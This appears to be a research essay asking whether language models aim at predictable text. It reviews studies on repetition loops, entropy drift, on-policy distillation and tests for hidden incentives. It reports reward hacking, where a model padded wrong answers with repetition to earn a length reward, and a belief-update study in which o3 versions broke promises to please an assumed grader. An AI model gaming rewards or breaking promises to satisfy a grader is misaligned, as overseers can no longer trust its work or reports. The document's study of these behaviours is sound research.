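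Web text increasingly includes language model output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when a model trains on such text, but that the effect is unclear. The text is still fixed during any one training run, but a model that overused B would leave more Bs on the web, and its successor would learn to use B more often just by predicting accurately. Text could become more predictable this way without any model aiming for it.

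On-policy distillation brings a model's own text into training more directly. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model scores each token by

ln p_teacher − ln p_student

A positive score makes the student more likely to produce that token again. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that this could suddenly fill the student's responses with repetition. They trained students with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They counted a response as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed to less than a tenth of their size.

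At first, almost no responses were repetitive, and accuracy rose. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all responses came to reach the length limit, the share that were repetitive jumped to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy fell sharply. This happened in all three student-teacher pairs. Afterward, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average score was four to nine times that of other tokens.

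The teacher scores repetition highly because it also assigns a high probability to a loop continuing, as *Mismatch Matters* found when a teacher took over from looping students. As the student repeats more, loops make up more of its training text, and their high scores train it to repeat even more.

This is close to rewarding predictable text, but it doesn't reward steering toward it, because Luo and colleagues' method scores each token by itself and gives it no credit for making later tokens easier to predict. The training does reward the student for continuing a loop, and as loops become more common in the student's own text, it has more chances to earn that reward.

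The remedy mixes complete, correct solutions into the training and penalises the student for moving too far from its starting point. It prevented the sudden collapse, and the smaller student averaged 36.1% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 28.9% without the remedy.

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found a simpler cause for some of the extra length: the student and teacher may use different tokens to end a response, so the teacher gives the student a low score for stopping. Treating the tokens as equivalent substantially reduced the extra length in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, though responses could grow longer again late in training. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising repetition in a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so repetition isn't confined to small students.

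The way training combines the scores can also favour very long or very short text. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a student with a poor average score per token can improve it by padding its response with tokens that score close to zero. For example, a total score of −20 averages −0.2 over 100 tokens but only −0.01 over 2,000. When a response opened with safe phrases that scored well, the student instead learned to stop early.

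### A reward that taught a model to repeat

Reinforcement learning often scores a whole response at once, so every token can affect the reward. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B to write long reasoning, then trained it on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. They wanted the model to think longer when it couldn't find the answer, so they penalised long wrong answers less than short ones.

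The reward followed a cosine curve between the values they set for very short responses and for responses near the limit of 14,336 tokens.

| Length of response | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| A quarter of the limit | 1.9 | −8.5 |
| Half the limit | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| Three quarters of the limit | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Just under the limit | 1.0 | 0.0 |

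A response that reached the limit scored −10. A model that couldn't solve a problem could therefore gain about 7 points by lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter of the limit to three quarters.

With enough training, the model began lengthening its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They describe the repetition as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The pressure to repeat was stronger when the model answered fewer problems correctly, because more of its responses then earned the reward for long wrong answers.

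Their remedy was to subtract 0.05 points from the reward for each token in any 40-token run that had already appeared in the response. Stretching the wrong answer with 7,168 repeated tokens would still gain 7 points for length but would now lose about 358. With the penalty, responses became shorter and the model did better on tests. The penalty worked better when it applied to the repeated tokens than when it lowered the score of the whole response, presumably because this showed the model more precisely what to avoid.

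In this case, training did reward repetition. A different decoder might have broken up the repeated passages, but the reward would still have favoured long wrong answers. The model could have learned to pad them in another way. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards for longer responses.

Even so, the original reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and how long the response was. A wrong answer padded with thousands of random words would have scored as well as one padded to the same length with a repeated sentence. The model learned to repeat because repetition made its responses longer, not because the reward favored predictable text.

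## Could a fault that decoding removes have been a goal?

When a new decoder stops the loops, it is tempting to conclude that the model was never aiming for them. The argument has four steps:

1. The decoder is a procedure outside the network.
2. Changing the decoder, and nothing else, removes the loops.
3. Therefore the loops came from the decoder.
4. Therefore the network was not aiming for them.

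The mistake is in step 3. The loops depended on the old decoder, but they may also have depended on something in the network. The new decoder doesn't change the learned distribution, so if the network was biased towards predictable text before, it still is.

A decoder can hide a model's goal just as it can hide an accidental fault. A chess program connected to a filter that forbids the moves it rates highest would lose most of its games, and a spectator would see little sign that it was built to win. But its ratings of the moves would not change, and it would start winning again once someone removed the filter.

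Suppose one network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", which matches how often people write it there. A second network gives it 0.60 because it is biased toward words that lead to predictable text, and it lowers the probabilities of "the", "your" and "that" by the same proportion. If the decoder bans "all", both networks produce "the" 59% of the time, "your" 27% and "that" 14%. Nobody could tell from this output which network had the bias.

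Pure sampling would reveal the difference, because one network would write "all" 44% of the time and the other 60%. So GPT-2 Large's pure samples count as evidence against a strong lean in that model, while stopping the same loops with a repetition penalty does not.

### Faults that only new weights can fix

If a fault persists under every decoder and only retraining removes it, the cause is in the network, but that doesn't make the fault a goal. A calculator with the wrong value of pi will get the area of a circle wrong no matter who presses the keys. Fixing it requires changing the device, even though the calculator has no goal of giving wrong answers.

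Qwen3-4B's loops under pure sampling are a fault of this kind. The weight edits in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* also worked with the repetition penalty switched off. But a copying habit and a preference for predictable text would both be in the weights, so a successful edit doesn't show which one it changed.

### Can the model and the decoder share a goal?

In one sense, some of the loops did reflect a goal. A traditional chess engine combines a function that scores positions with a search for moves that lead to high scores. The scoring function alone doesn't play chess, but the whole engine plays to win. GPT-2 with beam search is similar. The network supplies probabilities, and the search looks for text with a high overall probability. If someone bans that text, the search finds the next most probable text it can reach.

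Changing the decoder does remove this goal, because the search was half of it. But a programmer wrote the goal into the decoder, so no experiment is needed to discover it. The description also fits greedy decoding less well, since greedy decoding never compares where the options lead.

Whether a preference persists when someone runs the network with different software matters more than whether the combination of network and beam search counts as a "goal". The preference persists only if it is in the network's weights, because the beam search is not copied with them. One participant in an online discussion of steering said that beam search makes almost any model look ahead within a sentence, but he found it hard to believe that adding it would make much difference to whether a model is safe.

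### What would a predictability goal predict?

Since removing loops can't settle the matter, the evidence has to come from cases where a predictability goal and the rival explanations lead to different results. There are at least three:

- **A lean at temperature 1.** The network should give extra probability to tokens with easy continuations, beyond how often those tokens occur in the training text. A network that only predicts might make errors, but it has no general reason to err in that direction.
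- **New routes.** If something blocks one kind of predictable text, the model should move to another kind. If a loop is only a copying habit, blocking the copies should mostly end the repetition.
- **Growth with ability.** A more capable model should be better at making its text predictable. If loops come from errors in learning, better models should have fewer of them.

The lean is the most basic of these predictions because it follows directly from the hypothesis. The other two need extra assumptions, since a model could have the goal but be too weak to find a new route to it, and a larger model might not inherit the goal.

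### Does freely sampled text become easier to predict?

A network that consistently favoured easy continuations should become more certain as it generated text. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how certainty changes over long texts. They generated text from four networks by pure sampling and recorded the entropy of the next word after about 700 words. The table converts that entropy to perplexity. A perplexity of 24 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. LSTMs are an older type of network than transformers.

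| Network and training text | On human text | On its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web text | 23.7 | 61.2 |

All four became less certain. The size of GPT-2's rise in uncertainty is approximate because OpenAI hadn't released its own test data, so the human text for that model was a set of New York Times articles.

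Training doesn't guarantee a drift in either direction. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates Braverman and colleagues' limit on how far a model's entropy can move away from its loss on human text. The limit is so loose for long texts that even a very accurate model could end up far too uncertain or far too certain. Suppose a model writes perfectly but has one chance in 1,000, at each word, of switching permanently to random words. This raises its loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per word, yet 63% of its texts will have switched by the thousandth word. If it switched to a loop instead, its entropy would fall towards zero with the same small increase in loss.

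The upward drift therefore occurs in real networks, and not only in those from 2019. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories or computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but their entropy kept rising as they generated their own.

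Like Holtzman and colleagues, Cao and colleagues blame errors that build up. Cao and colleagues trace these errors to rare tokens, which a network saw too seldom in training to continue well. Their explanation does not involve a preference for predictable or unpredictable text.

But an average can hide a minority of texts that loop. If 7% of GPT-2's texts had ended in loops with an entropy near zero, they would have lowered the average by only about 0.4 bits, which is small compared with the measured rise of 1.4 bits. The rise is good evidence against a general tendency towards predictable text, but it can't rule out one that appears only in certain contexts.

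### Individual words lean the other way

Drift builds up over hundreds of words, so it is indirect evidence of how a network chooses each word. Braverman and colleagues designed a correction that gives more direct evidence. For each candidate next word, they calculated how uncertain the network would be about the word after it and adjusted the candidate's probability accordingly. They set the strength of the adjustment to the value that best predicted human text.

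The best adjustment made words less likely when they led to more uncertainty about the following word, which is very close to building a predictability goal by hand. If the network already favoured predictability too much, the best adjustment would have done the opposite. In an LSTM, the adjustment lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, people choose A 60% of the time, and the entropy of the next token is 3 bits after A and 0.5 bits after B. Suppose the network gives A too much probability, 65%. The correction multiplies each token's probability by 2 to the power −αH, where H is the entropy that follows it, and then rescales. With α = 0.123, the weights become 0.503 for A and 0.335 for B, and rescaling gives 60% and 40%. A network with a predictability goal would give A too little probability, so the correction would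 need a negative α.

The result comes from an old and fairly small network, and it covers only the prediction of the next word. It is also an average, so ordinary errors could hide a lean towards predictable text in a few contexts. But it compares a word's probability with how often people use the word, which is the right thing to measure, and the error is the opposite of the one that the predictability goal requires.

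Cao and colleagues extended the adjustment to account for the entropy of the whole remaining text. They proved that this can stop the drift without making the model worse at predicting human text, provided that another model can predict future entropy well enough. The procedure is too slow to use, but the proof means that a network could learn to avoid tokens with uncertain continuations simply because doing so corrects an error. Finding a component that does this would therefore show a predictability goal only if the network avoided such tokens more than the training text justifies.

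### Models trained to follow instructions

Cao and colleagues found that instruction training lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text, and that the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with less entropy than their loss would warrant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the change was greater in larger models, but this didn't hold in every family.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models produce unusually predictable text. It estimated less entropy per word in long samples from models offered by Mistral and by a service called Blablador than in a collection of natural American speech. This is weak evidence about any network's learned distribution. The paper warns that at least one of its estimates is probably wrong because of the sample size. It also left every setting except temperature at the service's default, so truncation may have affected the text, and it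 compared the models' writing with speech.

The finding by Cao and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because they sampled at temperature 1 and compared each model with its own base version. A goal of writing predictable text would produce this result, but so would training on a narrower range of answers. Developers reward clear and helpful replies, and a model that has learned to write them will be more certain and worse at predicting stories from an internet forum. Hyperfitting had the same two effects.

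Separating the two explanations would require comparing an instruction-tuned model's choices with the answers it was trained to give, not with human text in general. If an opening appeared in 40% of those answers but the model used it 60% of the time, and if the openings it overused were consistently followed by text that is easy to predict, the predictability goal would look more plausible. Such a goal would be hardest to rule out in instruction-tuned models, because training that scores whole responses can reward a token for what follows it.

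### When a penalty blocks one route

Repetition penalties can lead a model to produce variants of the text it was repeating, such as the extra spaces that appeared in copied notes under DRY. The decoder's arithmetic is enough to produce such variants, though they can look like a search for new ways to repeat the text.

Suppose the exact copy has a probability of 0.99, the same word with an extra space 0.006, and everything else 0.004. A penalty of 10 reduces the weight of the exact copy to 0.000045. After rescaling, the version with the extra space has a probability of about 0.6, a hundred times what it was, although the network's score for it has not changed.

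To find a new route, the model would have to respond to the block itself, not just take the next most likely token. One sign would be a switch to a very different kind of easy text, such as counting upwards or reciting the alphabet, that had been unlikely before anything blocked the loop. A near-copy of the loop wouldn't be such a sign, because it was already the next most likely continuation.

Chen and Wang's tests suggest that few blocked loops turn into other loops. DRY eliminated all 123 loops that had no breaker or had at least eight tokens in a row without one. Loops with closely spaced breakers rose only from 70 to 83, which could easily be chance among 1,780 outputs.

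They also tried a hard block on two models, forbidding any token that had already followed the same 24 tokens at least twice. No detectable loops remained, and the share of requested items that the models supplied rose slightly, from 34.0% to 39.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 66.1% to 72.0% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A model could still repeat itself without triggering the loop detector, for instance by scattering the same few entries through a table. But when Chen and Wang added both DRY and their count term, duplicates fell from 28.1% to 15.0% of Qwen3-4B's items and from 23.0% to 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. We would expect the opposite if the models were trying to repeat themselves in other ways. The tests didn't measure how predictable the remaining text was, so the models could have switched to text that was easy to predict but not repetitive.

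An anecdotal report about poetry offers a better candidate for a new route. One online commenter says that some chat models, asked for an unrhymed poem, start as instructed but gradually slip back into rhyme. Older base models usually finish the unrhymed poem and begin something else. The commenter blames training that scores whole responses, which can teach a model to steer its text back towards something that scores well. Rhyme is somewhat predictable, but a model would behave the same way if it had learned that people like rhyming poems.

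### Does it grow with ability?

Larger models mostly loop less, and reasoning models mostly loop more on hard problems than on easy ones. Both trends are easier to explain if looping comes from errors in learning than if it is a skill that improves with ability. However, larger models aren't always better at getting out of a loop once it starts.

A capable model with the goal of producing predictable text could write bland, conventional prose, which would be less conspicuous than printing a university's name two hundred times. Entropy would fall in either case, so it may be a better measure of such a goal than the number of loops.

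Cao and colleagues measured how the gap between a base model's entropy and its loss on human text changes with model size. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, their fitted trends imply that a model ten times as large has a gap about 26% smaller on Wikipedia and stories, and 55% smaller on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference to the gap on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks faster in the newer families because their training data changed, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

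The gap would also shrink if models made fewer errors, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that a predictability goal is growing. The clearer sign would be base models that pass zero and become too certain about their own text, but even the largest base models were still too uncertain.

### Testing for steering with neutral letters

All this evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes. In 2022, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment tried to test directly whether language models choose a token because of what will come after it. They were interested in offensive rather than predictable text, but the same design problems arise.

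Their prompts offered a model two options and told it to choose between them with equal probability. One option, labelled with a letter such as A, contained profanity and false claims, and the other, labelled B, was a polite greeting. They then measured the probabilities of the two letters. The letters themselves are harmless, so a model that gave A a lower probability than B seemed to be taking into account the text it would have to produce after choosing A.

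Murphy and Kinniment ran more than 1,000 prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and on four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably avoided the offensive option, compared with the GPT-3 models and with control prompts in which both options were offensive or both were harmless. The prompts reused about 32 pairs of options in about 25 templates, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts would, and Murphy and Kinniment advised readers to allow for more error than their charts showed.

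They also recognized a more serious weakness. The letter A appears beside the offensive text in the prompt, so a model might give A a low probability because of that association alone, regardless of what it would have to write later.

They planned a follow-up to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would ask the model to write out the whole chosen option, and others would ask only for its letter. If the model avoided A because of text it would write later, it should avoid A more when it expected to write out the option. If it was reacting to nearby words, the type of prompt should matter less. They had started this experiment but had no results when they described it.

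Another participant in the discussion doubted that even a positive result would mean much. If a prompt says that an assistant never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will avoid a letter that leads to an offensive sentence, because such a sentence is unlikely in that document. Murphy suggested leaving out such instructions. That helps with the prompt, but a model can also learn from its training that assistants avoid offensive text, and avoiding the letter would then still be an accurate prediction.

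A version of the test for the predictability goal could avoid some of these difficulties. A coin flip might decide between two letters, one leading to a single word repeated fifty times and the other to a list of fifty random words. A model that only predicts should give each letter half the probability. A model with the goal should favour the letter for the repeated word, more strongly when it has to write out the option. Researchers would still need control prompts, because people may describe simple options more often than difficult ones.

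### Rare tokens with easy continuations

Murphy and Kinniment also sketched a test for models that have had only pretraining. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text. An ordinary sentence follows it 9,999 times, and an odd string of symbols that leads into an endless row of the letter a follows it once. A model that predicts the data should give those symbols a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this", while a model that was trying to make its later predictions easy should give them a much higher probability.

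They warned that finding such cases would mean searching an enormous training set. This is at least possible for Pythia, whose training data is public. But a single case would be almost useless, because no network can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 accurately from one example. A fairer test would compare many rare tokens that lead to easy text with equally rare tokens that lead to difficult text. Ordinary errors should affect both groups, so a consistent difference between them would be the lean the hypothesis predicts.

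### Unit tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* contains an even simpler test, which is almost a small version of the predictability goal. At each step, a learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes one of the next step's numbers perfectly predictable.

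With ordinary gradient training, as in pretraining, learners almost never learned to make this trade-off. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A learner that happened to guess high had easier targets, so it scored well and was more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up guessing high.

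Developers of language models also compare candidate models and keep the best. If they test the candidates on fixed documents, no candidate can score better by changing the text it has to predict. That would be more of a risk if the test used text that the candidates had influenced.

A companion test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. Yet with Q-learning, a standard method, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

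The learner's behaviour resembles planning, but a correlation in its experience produced it. A learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it collects the benefit of its last move as it cooperates again. Its records then make cooperation look as good as defection. A language model that failed such a test might do so for a similarly uninteresting reason.

One of the paper's authors later proposed applying the tests to language models. The difficulty is that they evaluate ways of training, not finished models, and a finished language model has no obvious way of being told what to maximise. The author considered two solutions:

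- A prompt could explain the game. A failure would be hard to interpret, because it might depend on the wording.
- Further training could reward the model for the current round only. If it still cooperated, the author would regard this as fairly strong evidence that something was wrong, and would handle the model with extreme caution.

The author gave no results. In both versions, a model may cooperate because it is imitating its training data, which contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including many arguments for cooperating. One suggestion was to set the game in an invented language, far from anything in that data. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the paper describing it is probably in the training data too.

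### Changing what a model believes

A newer method tests for a goal by changing a model's beliefs and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used it to find out whether models act to please the automatic grader that scores them in training. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

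They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% when they said it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The early version's behaviour depended much less on what the documents said about the grader, so this is a disposition that did grow during training.

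Both sets of documents drew attention to honesty, which probably made all the copies keep promises more often. Comparing the two copies removes much of that effect. Højmark and colleagues also trained the beliefs in instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

A similar experiment could test for the predictability goal. Researchers could use documents to teach one copy of a model that a neutral word is always followed by simple, repetitive text, and another copy that it is followed by complicated text. If the model values predictable text, the first copy should use the word more often. Both sets of documents would have to mention the word equally often and in the same kinds of sentence. Otherwise the copies would learn different frequencies for it, and ordinary prediction would explain the result.
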